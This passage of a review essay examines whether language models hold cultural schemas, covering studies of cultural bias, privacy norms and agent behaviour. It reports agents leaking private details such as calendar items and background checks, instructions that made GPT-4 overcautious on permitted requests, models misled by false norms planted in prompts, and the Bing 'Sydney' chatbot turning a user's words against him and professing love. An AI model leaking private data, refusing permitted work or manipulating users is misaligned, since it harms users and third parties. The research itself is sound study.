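The default was closer to the models' estimates for the United States than to the country's survey averages. Among the survey averages of all 90 societies, those of the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest to the default, depending on the model. A person who asks a model about manners without naming a country is therefore likely to get the model's estimate of American norms, including its errors.

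Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found a similar default inside three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B). They used another language model to help write 9,261 everyday scenarios based on an Australian website's profiles of 75 countries. They then measured how much naming a country changed a model's internal numbers just before it answered. Naming the United States changed them least in all three models. Across countries, larger changes went with larger improvements in the model's advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This is good evidence that the models start from American assumptions and adjust when another country is named.

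### Moral values

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' estimates of moral values with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models were more accurate for Western societies and especially inaccurate for the Middle East. The full study appeared that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*.

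The survey measured six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers asked several of OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer the same questions. They also tested some of Meta's and Google's models. The models overestimated how strongly people in the United States, Canada and Australia hold these concerns, and underestimated how strongly people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia do. To check whether using English caused these errors, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

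The two studies' results on purity are compatible. The models in the moral study generally underestimated how much people care about purity, whereas those in the norms study were best at estimating how norms about vulgar behaviour, which psychologists associate with purity, vary across societies. A model could underestimate concern for purity everywhere and still correctly identify the countries where it is strongest.

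The models in the moral study were also older, and its participants, who answered online, may be more educated and more connected to the wider world than other people in their countries. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, suspects that the errors come partly from the training text and partly from how companies make chatbots acceptable to users, but the study does not separate these causes. According to UMass Amherst (2026), Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

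### Studies with better results

Some studies report much higher correlations across countries. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, used a survey of 125 countries that asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and how many of their compatriots they thought would do so. In nearly every country, people underestimated how many others would give. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates of the gap between perceived and actual willingness correlated with the real gaps at 0.77.

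This result is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the prompt already contained half of the answer. The gap is a country's actual willingness to contribute minus what people believe about others, and the researchers had given the model the actual willingness, along with facts such as the country's income and average age. Swapping the countries' names but not the other information barely changed the errors, so Claude was reasoning well from data about a country, not drawing on knowledge of its culture. When the prompt contained only the country's name, its estimates of what people believe about others were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 at best.

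Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gives stronger evidence that a country's name can be enough to produce a roughly correct ranking. Wang asked two small open models to answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as people from 30 countries. When the prompt gave only a person's age and gender, the typical correlation between the model's country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, well above what much larger models achieved for everyday norms. However, the differences between countries were only about 22% of their real size.

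The subject of the questions probably explains much of this success. Correlations were near 0.80 for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, which journalists and researchers often compare across countries. The models did badly at estimating how safe people feel walking alone after dark. Wang suggests that a model recovers what people say publicly about a country, not what its residents report about themselves. This agrees with Eriksson and colleagues' explanation of the results for kissing and talking, although both explanations came after the data had been seen.

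Part of the difference between questions arose because the model misread the direction of some answer scales. It ranked the countries roughly backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, and on ten of these a high number meant a low level of what the question measured. When Wang labelled the ends of the scale in words, most of these reversals disappeared. Eriksson and colleagues had labelled both ends of their scale, so this mistake is unlikely to explain their weak correlations.

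Wang's study also shows how a correlation can overstate a model's accuracy. When Wang pooled the countries' averages for all 42 questions, the correlation was 0.82, but the typical correlation for a single question was only 0.44. The larger figure mostly reflects differences between the questions, such as the length of their answer scales. Wang also compared the model with a method that uses no AI and simply averages the survey results of a country's neighbours. This method ranked countries about as well as the model did and came much closer to their actual averages. The same comparison for everyday norms would show whether a language model adds anything to survey results from neighbouring countries.

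### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Eriksson and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the compression. The models may lack knowledge of particular societies, the prompts may fail to bring it out, or the models may have the knowledge but convert it badly into numbers. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Of the possible explanations, poor conversion into numbers is the least likely to account fully for the weak correlations. If a model shrank every difference by the same proportion, as Model X does in the example, the correlation would not change.

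Arif and colleagues show that a false statement in the prompt can make a model answer wrongly about a culture even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. In one of their scenarios, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the prompt falsely states that Indonesians open gifts immediately. Such false statements reduced the share of Llama's answers that matched the documented norm to about 18%. When the researchers prevented the model from drawing on the false statement, the share rose to 58%, about the same as when the prompt stated no norm.

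The prompts about everyday norms contained no false statements, so any failure by the models to use their knowledge must have a different cause, such as a bias toward American assumptions. Prompting in local languages improved the results, which suggests that models leave some knowledge unused when prompted in English. But even in the local languages, no model's cross-cultural correlation rose above 0.43.

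## From stating a norm to acting on it

Language models seem to leave some of their knowledge of other societies unused until a prompt brings it out. Similarly, a person who can explain why it is rude to read messages at dinner may do it the same evening. Anthropologists have tried to explain why people act on some cultural ideas but can only recite others. Their explanations suggest testing whether language models act on the norms they can state. Since 2024, researchers have run several such tests, many on AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching a website or sending an email.

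### Why knowing a norm is not enough

In D'Andrade's summary, Melford Spiro, an American anthropologist who studied Buddhism in Burma, distinguished four levels at which people internalise ideas. At the first, a person knows of an idea but may be indifferent to it or reject it. At the second, the person repeats the idea as a cliché but seldom acts on it. At the third, the person believes the idea and it guides their behaviour. At the fourth, it also stirs strong feelings and drives the person to act. The guidebook visitor in Iran is at the first level with *taarof*. A host who presses food on guests as a matter of course is at the third, and one who lies awake because a guest left hungry is at the fourth.

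*Human Motives and Cultural Models* (1992), a collection edited by D'Andrade and Claudia Strauss, proposed that schemas can act as motives. A schema for marriage, for example, helps people recognise a marriage, but it can also include the goal of having a good one. In her chapter, Strauss described working men in Rhode Island who readily said that anyone could get ahead through hard work. This belief had little influence on what most of them did. Their schema of the breadwinner influenced them much more, although they seldom described it as a value because they saw supporting a family as simply what a man had to do. The norm that people state most readily may therefore not be the one that motivates them.

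William Dressler, who worked in Brazil and Alabama, measured how closely people live by the models they share. He called this cultural consonance. He first used consensus analysis to find out what a community agrees on, such as what a household needs for a good life, and then compared each person's life with that shared model. For example, if a community agrees on 20 such things and a family has 12, the family's consonance is 0.6. Dressler found that people with low consonance tended to have higher blood pressure and more symptoms of depression. Many of them knew and wanted the life their neighbours described but could not afford it, so failing to live by a shared model need not reflect ignorance or indifference.

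Ann Swidler, who explained Americans' talk about marriage as a tool kit, accepts that people internalise a great deal of culture but thinks most of it has little effect on what they do. *Culture and Social Psychology* takes a position between hers and Spiro's, in which internalised culture can be strongly or weakly tied to action. The strength of the tie depends partly on whether a situation activates the knowledge.

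### What to expect of a machine

If a system has only stated knowledge of a norm, it should answer questions about the norm well but apply it badly when nothing in the task brings it up. A reminder should then help a great deal. It should help much less if the system already recognises that the norm applies but is not disposed to comply.

A language model whose actions don't match its answers may still have the relevant schema, since people don't always act on their stated values either. Psychologists call this the value-action gap and have studied it in people who favour recycling but don't recycle. What makes the gap larger or smaller is therefore more useful evidence about a model's schemas than the gap alone.

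### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether seven language models choose actions that match the values they state. For every combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health and religion, they asked each model how far it agreed with each of 56 values. They then showed it two written actions for each value, one that expressed the value and one that went against it, and asked it to choose. A language model wrote the 14,784 actions in the dataset, and people checked samples of them.

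The study's main measure makes the gap look larger than it is. Called F1, it gives credit only for values that the model rejects both times:

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

Here B is the number of values the model rejects in both tasks, and M is the number on which its two responses conflict. Suppose a model accepts 72 of 100 values in both tasks, rejects 12 in both and gives conflicting responses on 16. It is consistent on 84% of the values, but its F1 is 24/40, or 0.6. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, yet their responses conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases.

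In some models, the clashes between stated values and chosen actions went mostly one way. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it 1,385 times, and did the reverse only 36 times. The wording of the actions may explain some of this. For "social power" at work in India, the action that expressed the value described someone who makes decisions for the team, delegates effectively and keeps everyone to the schedule. A person who dislikes the idea of social power could easily approve of that manager.

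A model that chooses between two descriptions is also still answering a question. Shen and colleagues therefore measured whether models are consistent across two kinds of statement, not how the models act.

Before acting on a norm, a person has to see that a situation involves it. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) tested this step with the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States. GPT-4o and people from each country read the plots and wrote rules of thumb that the stories brought to mind, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married. Other people from the same countries found the model's rules about as accurate as the human ones (slightly less so for China) but less specific to the culture. Telling the model to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference.

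### Asking about privacy, then watching

Privacy provides a better test of action because a message either reveals something or does not. These tests use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. It holds that whether sharing information is right depends on whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms, so no information is private in itself. If someone's calendar lists a job interview, a message to their partner can mention it, but a message to their manager should not. Such privacy norms are ordinary social norms, and people often apply them without thinking.

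*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares models' answers about privacy norms with their actions in the same cases. The researchers collected 493 norms from American privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from the public. For each norm, they prepared a record of an agent at work. In one, the agent has read a user's notes and calendar, which mention talks with other companies, and is about to email the user's manager. The researchers asked each model whether sending the sensitive information would be acceptable. Separately, they gave it the same record and had it write the email. They repeated both tests with an added instruction to protect privacy. The table shows results for five of the nine models.

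| Model | Correct answers | Emails or messages that leaked | Leaks with the privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% | 39.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 33.5% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% | 20.5% |

In almost every case, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that sharing the information would be wrong, but it then shared the information in more than a third of the cases. Its near-perfect answers may overstate its ability to tell proper disclosures from improper ones, because the right answer was always no, and a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the model contradicted itself when it shared information after answering that doing so would be wrong.

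Llama 3 8B gave the worst answers but leaked the least, partly because it was less helpful. In some messages, it avoided a leak by promising to send the information later. A model's knowledge of a norm, whether good or poor, was therefore not a reliable guide to how it acted.

The instruction to protect privacy made little difference to what the models sent. It led the stronger models to write more about privacy in their notes before acting, but sometimes they leaked the information even after writing about privacy. This looks more like someone at Spiro's second level, who repeats the principle and then ignores it, than like the guidebook visitor, who only needs a reminder.

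### Agents in 2026

Newer agents responded much better to reminders. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with apps such as a calendar, messages and a to-do list. In one task, Nora wants a status update, and the user asks the agent to send her the remaining items on the to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent her all 12, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner.

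When the agents worked from a written description of the apps, they leaked something on 67.9% of the tasks on average, ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from a search for situations in which other models leaked, so the rates are useful for ranking agents but not for estimating how often they leak in ordinary use.

Goel and Gurevych told agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro to name the recipient and list the norms for writing to that person before composing the message. Among the tasks that the agents did not refuse, the share with a leak fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The instruction did not contain the norms, so the models already knew them, and they mostly followed them once they had written them down.

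However, the models may have needed only a signal to be selective, not a statement of the norm. A plainer instruction to read only what the task required and leave out neighbouring items reduced leaks nearly as much, to 19.0%.

A second test, from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows which norms agents apply without help. It has 936 office tasks across 11 applications, such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra sends the hiring manager details from the candidate's background check. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and software, agents leaked credit card details in 17.1% of the cases where they should have withheld them, social security numbers in 29.4%, booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%.

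Credit card numbers are sensitive almost everywhere, and plenty of text warns against sharing them, whereas whether a hotel booking is sensitive depends on who is asking. We would expect this pattern from a system that follows explicit rules and is weaker at reading a situation. But people may also disagree more about whether bookings and preferences are sensitive. The standard for these tasks came largely from language models that judged each disclosure from the standpoint of three attitudes to privacy, with a further check against the text of privacy laws.

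### Unclear instructions

A person whose employer says "send her the remaining items" might also send everything. Before attributing the gap to a missing schema, we need to know how much of it disappears when the instructions make clear that norms matter.

Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, varied the instructions in detail. They wrote 618 requests that break a norm in one of 17 countries. One asks for a clock with a loud tick as a present for a friend in China who has just had a baby. Giving a clock is bad luck there because the phrase for it suggests seeing someone off at the end of life. The researchers recorded how often a model mentioned the problem in ordinary chat and as an agent on a shopping site or discussion forum. The table lists the shopping figure first.

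| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent with revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1% / 57.1% | 7.9% / 7.6% | 25.7% / 50.9% |
| GPT-4 | 22.0% / 46.9% | 5.4% / 6.0% | 32.2% / 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% / 51.0% | 12.2% / 9.0% | 44.9% / 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.2% / 53.4% | 2.5% / 1.2% | 9.6% / 27.1% |

The original instructions told agents to answer "N/A" if a task was impossible, without defining "impossible". The revised instructions listed breaking a cultural norm as a possible reason, required an explanation, and included two worked examples of such cases. With the revised instructions, the three OpenAI models raised the problem about as often as in chat or more, so much of the drop from chat to agent came from the original instructions. An agent's reply also consists mostly of its next action, which leaves less room to comment on etiquette.

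Clearer instructions helped less when the problem was on the web page rather than in the request. In another part of the study, the user asked only for a present, and the site offered nothing but loud clocks. Under the original instructions, GPT-4o accepted unsuitable content in 46.0% of shopping tasks and 57.4% of forum tasks. The revised instructions lowered the shopping figure to 31.9% but hardly changed the forum figure, and GPT-3.5 did worse on forum tasks than it had under the original instructions. Telling an agent to watch for norms evidently doesn't ensure that it recognises one in unfamiliar surroundings.

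The instructions also lowered GPT-4's rate of helpful answers to similar shopping requests that broke no norm, from 91.1% to 71.6%. They may have made the model overcautious.

### Training to obey the user

Developers reward models for doing what users ask, so an agent that finds a clock for a user who requested one may have learned to put the request ahead of whatever it knows about China. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that agents pick out the keywords they need for a task and miss the rest.

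Some results in *Capable but Careless* seem to support this explanation. The two agents that completed the most tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, were among the three that leaked most often. But part of this link comes from the scoring. An agent completes a task if its message includes every required item, so an agent that sends the whole list always succeeds.

Other results suggest that obedience was not the main cause of the leaks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% of the tasks and rarely leaked. When reminders had the three agents first name the recipient and the norms, they leaked less and completed 86.3% of the tasks, up from 63.2%. If they had leaked because they put the user's wishes above privacy, more attention to privacy should have made them less useful. It seems more likely that they had not worked out what the user wanted, including what to leave unsaid.

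### Weak perception in video

Real situations have no written description, so a model can also break a norm because it has misread the scene. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) tested models on 1,077 clips filmed from a participant's point of view. For each clip, the model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and then the best justification for it. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud. Helping is considerate, but stepping in may leave two people stuck, so the most appropriate action is to reach dry ground first.

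The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right on 53.7% of the 1,853 questions. People scored 92.4%, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 of the tasks and attributed more than 70% of the errors to judgements about norms and less than 25% to perception.

That division is uncertain, because anything a model failed to detect will be missing from its reasoning. The models also received a poor record of the scene, because the researchers combined one frame per second into a single image and left out the sound.

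A comparison within the study shows that perception can't account for the whole gap. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that received no images, scored 15.0% from the questions alone and 41.5% with another model's written description of the scene. That was slightly better than GPT-4o, which received the frames and scored 39.8%. Examples also helped. GPT-4o's score rose to 49.2% when it was given five similar cases with their answers, compared with 41.3% for five random cases, so some of its errors were apparently failures to retrieve the right norm.

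### Expecting others to punish a breach

Getting along with people also means anticipating how they will react when someone breaks a norm. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested whether models can do this. They asked 871 Americans about 450 breaches of everyday norms, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear, taken from a collection based partly on Reddit posts. The questions covered how the person responsible would feel, and what family and close friends, more distant acquaintances, and strangers would do and should do about it. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

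People expected observers to speak up more often when they were close to the offender. The share of "do nothing" answers rose from 22% for family and close friends to 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers, while the share for confrontation fell from 35% to 8%. The models expected much more punishment than people did, overpredicting gossip and verbal confrontation for every group, although the commercial models predicted inaction more often for strangers. People also thought that acquaintances would gossip but shouldn't. When asked what observers should do, the models chose gossip less and confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint.

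The models also underpredicted how often people expected family and close friends to feel some shame or guilt of their own when someone broke a norm. These emotions made up about 19% of people's answers but 4% to 11% of the models' answers. A model that predicts only anger will miss the possibility that a sister who feels ashamed of her brother may apologise for him or talk to him in private.

Rai and colleagues suggest that writing contains more outrage than restraint, and that training may reward models for taking a clear moral position. They tested neither explanation. The first is plausible, because people seldom write about the times they saw something rude and said nothing. The study also compares the models with people's expectations rather than with observed behaviour. People often overestimate how harshly others will react, so the models may be further from real behaviour than from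 the survey answers.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

No study has given several generations of models the same paired test of questions and actions. By 2024, the best models already answered almost every question in *PrivacyLens* correctly, so any narrowing since then of the gap between their answers and their actions has to come from changes in how they act.

The clearest sign of progress is that reminders to protect privacy now reduce leaks more. In 2024, such an instruction lowered GPT-4's leak rate by about two percentage points. In 2026, comparable instructions cut leaks by about two-thirds in three newer models. The tasks differed and the newer instructions were more specific, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

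Without a reminder, models have mixed results. In *AgentCIScope*, Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36.9%, each with the software that suited it best. Newer models do not always leak less. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, leaked on 94.4% of tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro from February, though Flash models are smaller.

GPT-6 Astra's 36.9% also shouldn't be compared with the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 100% by design because the researchers kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. Leaks vary from one attempt to the next, so GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have leaked on fewer of them on a second try. As an example of how large this variation is, Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks over five attempts at each.

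### What motivation could mean in a model

At Spiro's highest level, an idea makes a person act and feel that they must. The action and the feeling usually occur together in people, but tests of models measure only the action.

In this limited sense, a model has a motive to follow a norm if it is disposed to follow it without a reminder, in many settings, and when doing so interferes with something else it is trained to do. Claude Opus 4.7 is more disposed to keep private information private than Gemini 3.1 Pro is. Such dispositions depend partly on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked private information on 32.5% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but on 43.6% in OpenClaw, another program for running agents. Swidler similarly expects people's surroundings to influence what they do more than their ideas do.

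These tests provide little evidence of how strong a disposition is, because the agents rarely had to give anything up to keep a secret. Researchers could measure its strength by rewarding an agent for fuller messages and recording how large the reward has to be before the agent includes the private part. This would also help to separate an agent that doesn't notice the norm from one that notices it but discloses the information for the reward, because the first would leak even with no reward.

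None of these experiments provides evidence about whether a model feels obliged to follow a norm. An agent that leaves a medical appointment out of a message may feel nothing. Its written reasoning can't settle the question, because models learn from text in which people describe guilt and duty, and can produce similar sentences whether or not they feel anything. Leaking the appointment wouldn't show that the agent feels no obligation either, since people often break norms and feel guilty about it.

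## Whether the distinction holds and can be tested

An agent that leaks something it has just called private may lack a schema for privacy, or may have one that another part of its training overrides. To choose between these explanations, we have to assume that schemas differ from facts and that we could recognise a schema in a machine. Critics have reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### A word with too many meanings

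Sociologists have used "schema" to mean a metaphor (law as a system), a belief about how two things relate (law conflicts with religion) and a verdict (religion is irrelevant). Some mean a structure in a person's memory, while others mean an understanding available to everyone, like a well-known story. Leschziner and Brett (2021), in *Have Schemas Been Good To Think With?*, distinguish a "cognitivist" from a "culturalist" perspective on schemas. The two perspectives contradict each other, and sociologists often confuse them. They suggest that the ambiguity helped make the word popular, because it could serve as a narrower and more scientific substitute for "culture". In their view, the word's value for analysis "remains promissory".

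If a schema is a public understanding, there is little left to test once a language model reproduces it well. But if a schema is a structure in memory, the same output is only indirect evidence that the model has it, because different structures could produce that output.

*Cultural Schemas* removes much of the confusion by requiring that a cultural schema be a representation people share and can use automatically. This excludes private superstitions, which are not shared, and facts that take effort to recall. Boutyline and Soter also propose tests for these properties and use them to identify doubtful inferences in earlier research.

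Taylor and Stoltz (2020) use a stricter definition, describing schemas as implicit memory structures that people learn slowly and share unevenly. By this definition, a pattern that a language model learned over months of training might be a schema, but one it picked up from three examples in a prompt is not. They also point out that researchers who "recover" schemas from surveys are measuring what happens when people draw on them, and the same caution applies to a model's answers.

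A finer vocabulary also helps, because the husband who talked about his marriage "getting off the track" relied on at least four kinds of knowledge. He knew from experience what it is to move along a path, which is embodied knowledge in the sense of knowledge that depends on the body. People draw on such experience to form what the philosopher Mark Johnson and the linguist George Lakoff call an image schema, in this case the bare pattern of a start, a path and a goal. Applying this pattern to marriage gives the conceptual metaphor of marriage as a journey. The metaphor belongs to a larger cultural model in which a lasting marriage takes effort.

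Only the last of these is close to a cultural schema in Boutyline and Soter's sense. Image schemas are probably much the same everywhere, so they are hardly cultural, though groups differ in when they use them. A language model could learn the metaphor and the cultural model from text, without any experience of walking. Someone who says that models lack "schemas" therefore has to specify which of these they mean, but this does not show that the distinction is meaningless.

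### Rules that become habits

After ten years in Iran, the guidebook visitor follows the stated rule out of habit. Quinn did the reverse by putting Americans' unstated assumptions about marriage into words. If knowledge can move in both directions, facts and schemas may be the same knowledge at different stages of practice. In 2007, the psychologists William Cunningham and Philip Zelazo similarly proposed that quick and considered social judgements come from the same network of connections, and that the considered ones involve more reflection.

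*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, including Cunningham, accepts this picture but distinguishes two ways a norm can influence behaviour. An explicit norm begins as a memory that affects behaviour only when something brings it to mind. Repetition turns it into an implicit norm, which is stored in the connections themselves and affects behaviour without being recalled.

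Explicit and implicit norms respond differently to mental load and to argument. Keeping a list of digits in mind disrupts step-by-step reasoning from a rule but leaves a practised norm intact. In a 2007 experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, people under this kind of load still made their usual moral judgements but stopped rationalising them. Arguments can change how someone applies an explicit norm, while an implicit one changes mainly through repetition.

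Putting a habit into words also doesn't turn the habit into a fact. A 2021 study found that expert bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania, did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way", which conveyed much less than their skill contained. The boundary between facts and schemas may be gradual, but we can still ask which form of knowledge produced a particular response.

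Language models have a rough counterpart to the two forms, since a norm may be stated in the prompt or contained in the weights. Leibo and colleagues expect behaviour to follow implicit norms when the two conflict, and note that changing a model's weights shapes its behaviour more reliably than a prompt does. But when Arif and colleagues stated false norms in their prompts, the models often followed those instead of what they had learned about a country. An Iranian, by contrast, would be unlikely to start accepting food at the first offer because someone said that Iranians do so.

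The tendency to rely on the prompt may itself be in the weights, in which case an implicit norm still determined the result. But a prediction that can be reconciled with every result in this way is hard to test.

### People as pattern completers

A common criticism of language models is that they only complete patterns. Leibo and colleagues argue that people do this too, and that it explains how they follow norms. In their theory, a person begins with an observation, *o*, and adds a series of thoughts and memories, *z*, before acting. Each new thought depends on what came before:

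zₖ ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁))

Here p is a network such as a language model, φₖ turns everything so far into a question for it, and ~ means that the thought is sampled according to the network's probabilities. Some thoughts come instead from searching memory for whatever is most relevant. The action is the final completion.

In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she saw a plate instead of the banana, she would not need a memory that plates are inedible, because the network's weights already make eating one very unlikely. Bob's request works like a stated rule, and the knowledge about plates works like a schema.

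In social situations, people usually ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. A norm exists when a widespread convention of approval or disapproval supports a behaviour. Disapproval works mainly as information. If a friend tells you that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, you learn what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister never hears the remark. Learning from disapproval offers a solution to a weakness of the room network, which could not distinguish improper behaviour from merely unusual behaviour.

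If the theory is right, critics can't cite pattern completion as evidence that machines lack something people have. But the evidence for the theory is indirect. Leibo and colleagues report no new experiment, and much of the brain research they cite concerns language, such as a 2021 finding that a language model could predict most of the explainable variation in activity in the brain's language areas. People could process sentences by prediction and still follow norms in another way.

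The theory also starts with adults who already know their culture, so it explains little about where culture came from or how children acquire it. It represents Alice's hunger as a sentence in her memory, without explaining why she is hungry or why hunger matters to her. Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a language and culture have nearly the same network in familiar situations and differ mostly in their memories. This fits poorly with Strauss and Quinn's view that people share schemas only in part.

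The main argument for the pattern-completion theory is simplicity. Economists' theories of rational choice assume that a person maximises something and require a list of what that person values, while this theory assumes only pattern completion. However, a network trained on a whole culture contains an enormous amount of unlisted detail, so it is doubtful that the theory assumes less. The theory can also explain almost any behaviour by supposing that the person learned a pattern for it. Even so, anyone who thinks that machines lack something has to say what it is more precisely than "they only predict".

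### Traditions without membership

One candidate is membership of a society. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are better understood as cultural and social technologies than as intelligent agents. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. Holding information about manners, as a library does, is different from having manners. Evans is also one of Leibo's co-authors, and the two views are compatible, since a machine could complete patterns as people do without belonging to their society.

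*Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026), the outline of a talk, extends the argument. Generative AI retrieves and combines information by formula. Much of human culture is also formulaic, which Shalizi doesn't consider a bad thing. Formulas are traditions, so generative AI is mechanized tradition. Shalizi quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence, which dies with its owner, from intellect, which a community stores in things like the alphabet and passes on.

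The argument leaves open whether retrieving a form differs from having a schema. Shalizi cites *The Singer of Tales* (1960), in which Albert Lord described Yugoslav singers who composed long epic poems as they performed, using stock phrases and themes. These singers were masters of their tradition, so working by formula doesn't show that someone lacks a schema. The relevant ability is fitting the formulas to the occasion, as the singers did when they lengthened or shortened a tale for an audience.

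It can be hard to judge this from output alone, as a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, shows. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) analyses the transcript. Asked for its code name, the chatbot apologised and gave a reason for refusing, as polite English speakers do. When Roose kept pressing it on a subject it had asked to drop, it used his own phrases against him. Later it declared its love, and when he accused it of "love-bombing", it answered that he was "love-learning", a word it apparently made up.

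Jones and colleagues see this as communicative competence, the anthropologist Dell Hymes's term for the ability to communicate in ways that suit the culture and the context. Commentators at the time thought the chatbot was acting out a familiar science-fiction story about a machine with secret desires. Both readings could be right, because the chatbot may have retrieved a genre and fitted it to each of Roose's remarks. But this was one conversation, well known because it was so strange, and Jones and colleagues concede that any explanation of what the model was doing is conjectural unless someone can look inside it.

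The argument from membership is right that a chatbot has no standing among neighbours to lose if it accepts food too soon. But a person can have a schema without being a member of the society that shares it. After ten years in Iran, the visitor may have the schema for *taarof* while Iranians still regard them as a foreigner. A model that is not a member of any society could have a schema too, at least if having one means being able to use a shared pattern automatically.

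### Passing a test with stored facts

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It would pass any conversational test within that length, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. By the same reasoning, a model with enough stored facts could pass any test for schemas.

No real system could store a separate answer for every social scene. Suppose a scene has 20 features, such as who the host is and how often they have offered food, and each can take ten values. That makes 10²⁰ possible scenes. With a hundred trillion words of training text, there would still be a million scenes for every word. A model that did well on scenes drawn at random from these must be using regularities instead of stored answers.

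The regularities could still be explicit rules with a list of exceptions. The best new scenes for testing this are therefore ones where the published rules give no answer or a wrong one, but members of the culture agree when questioned separately. Mistakes can also help distinguish a schema from stored facts. After reading a story about a restaurant, people often remember details that the story left out, because their schema supplied them. A system that consulted only stored facts would have no reason to make these particular mistakes, but a model might also learn them from texts whose writers made them.

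Unprompted use is harder to test than it looks. Arif and colleagues named the country and either had models choose between two responses to a scenario or asked them to give advice in their own words. They conclude that models choose the documented behaviour far more often than they produce it. But guessing may explain most of that gap. If a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random between two options on the rest, the share it answers without guessing is twice the proportion it gets right, minus one. Romney and colleagues used the same reasoning.

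| Model | Correct choices | Estimated share known | Free advice that matched the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% | 51% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 67% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3% | 75% | 74.5% |

After this correction, the models produce the behaviour about as often as they recognise it. The correction is crude because models don't guess at random, and the judges of the free-form advice gave no credit for partly matching answers. Still, the uncorrected figures are poor evidence that the models have facts they can't use.

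When the researchers left out the country's name, free-form advice matched the norm in only 40% to 52% of cases. This isn't a fair test of unprompted use either, because the scenarios deliberately hid the country, so a person couldn't have known which norm applied. A better scenario would indicate the culture through names, dishes and ways of speaking, as real situations do.

A third kind of test is whether a system holds on to what it knows when someone contradicts it. In Arif and colleagues' experiments, this depended heavily on how the prompt presented a false norm. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, only 5% to 8% of answers still matched the real norm. When the user added a doubt about it, the share rose to between 43% and 91%. Naming the country did not help the models check the false norm, and it made two of them more likely to accept it.

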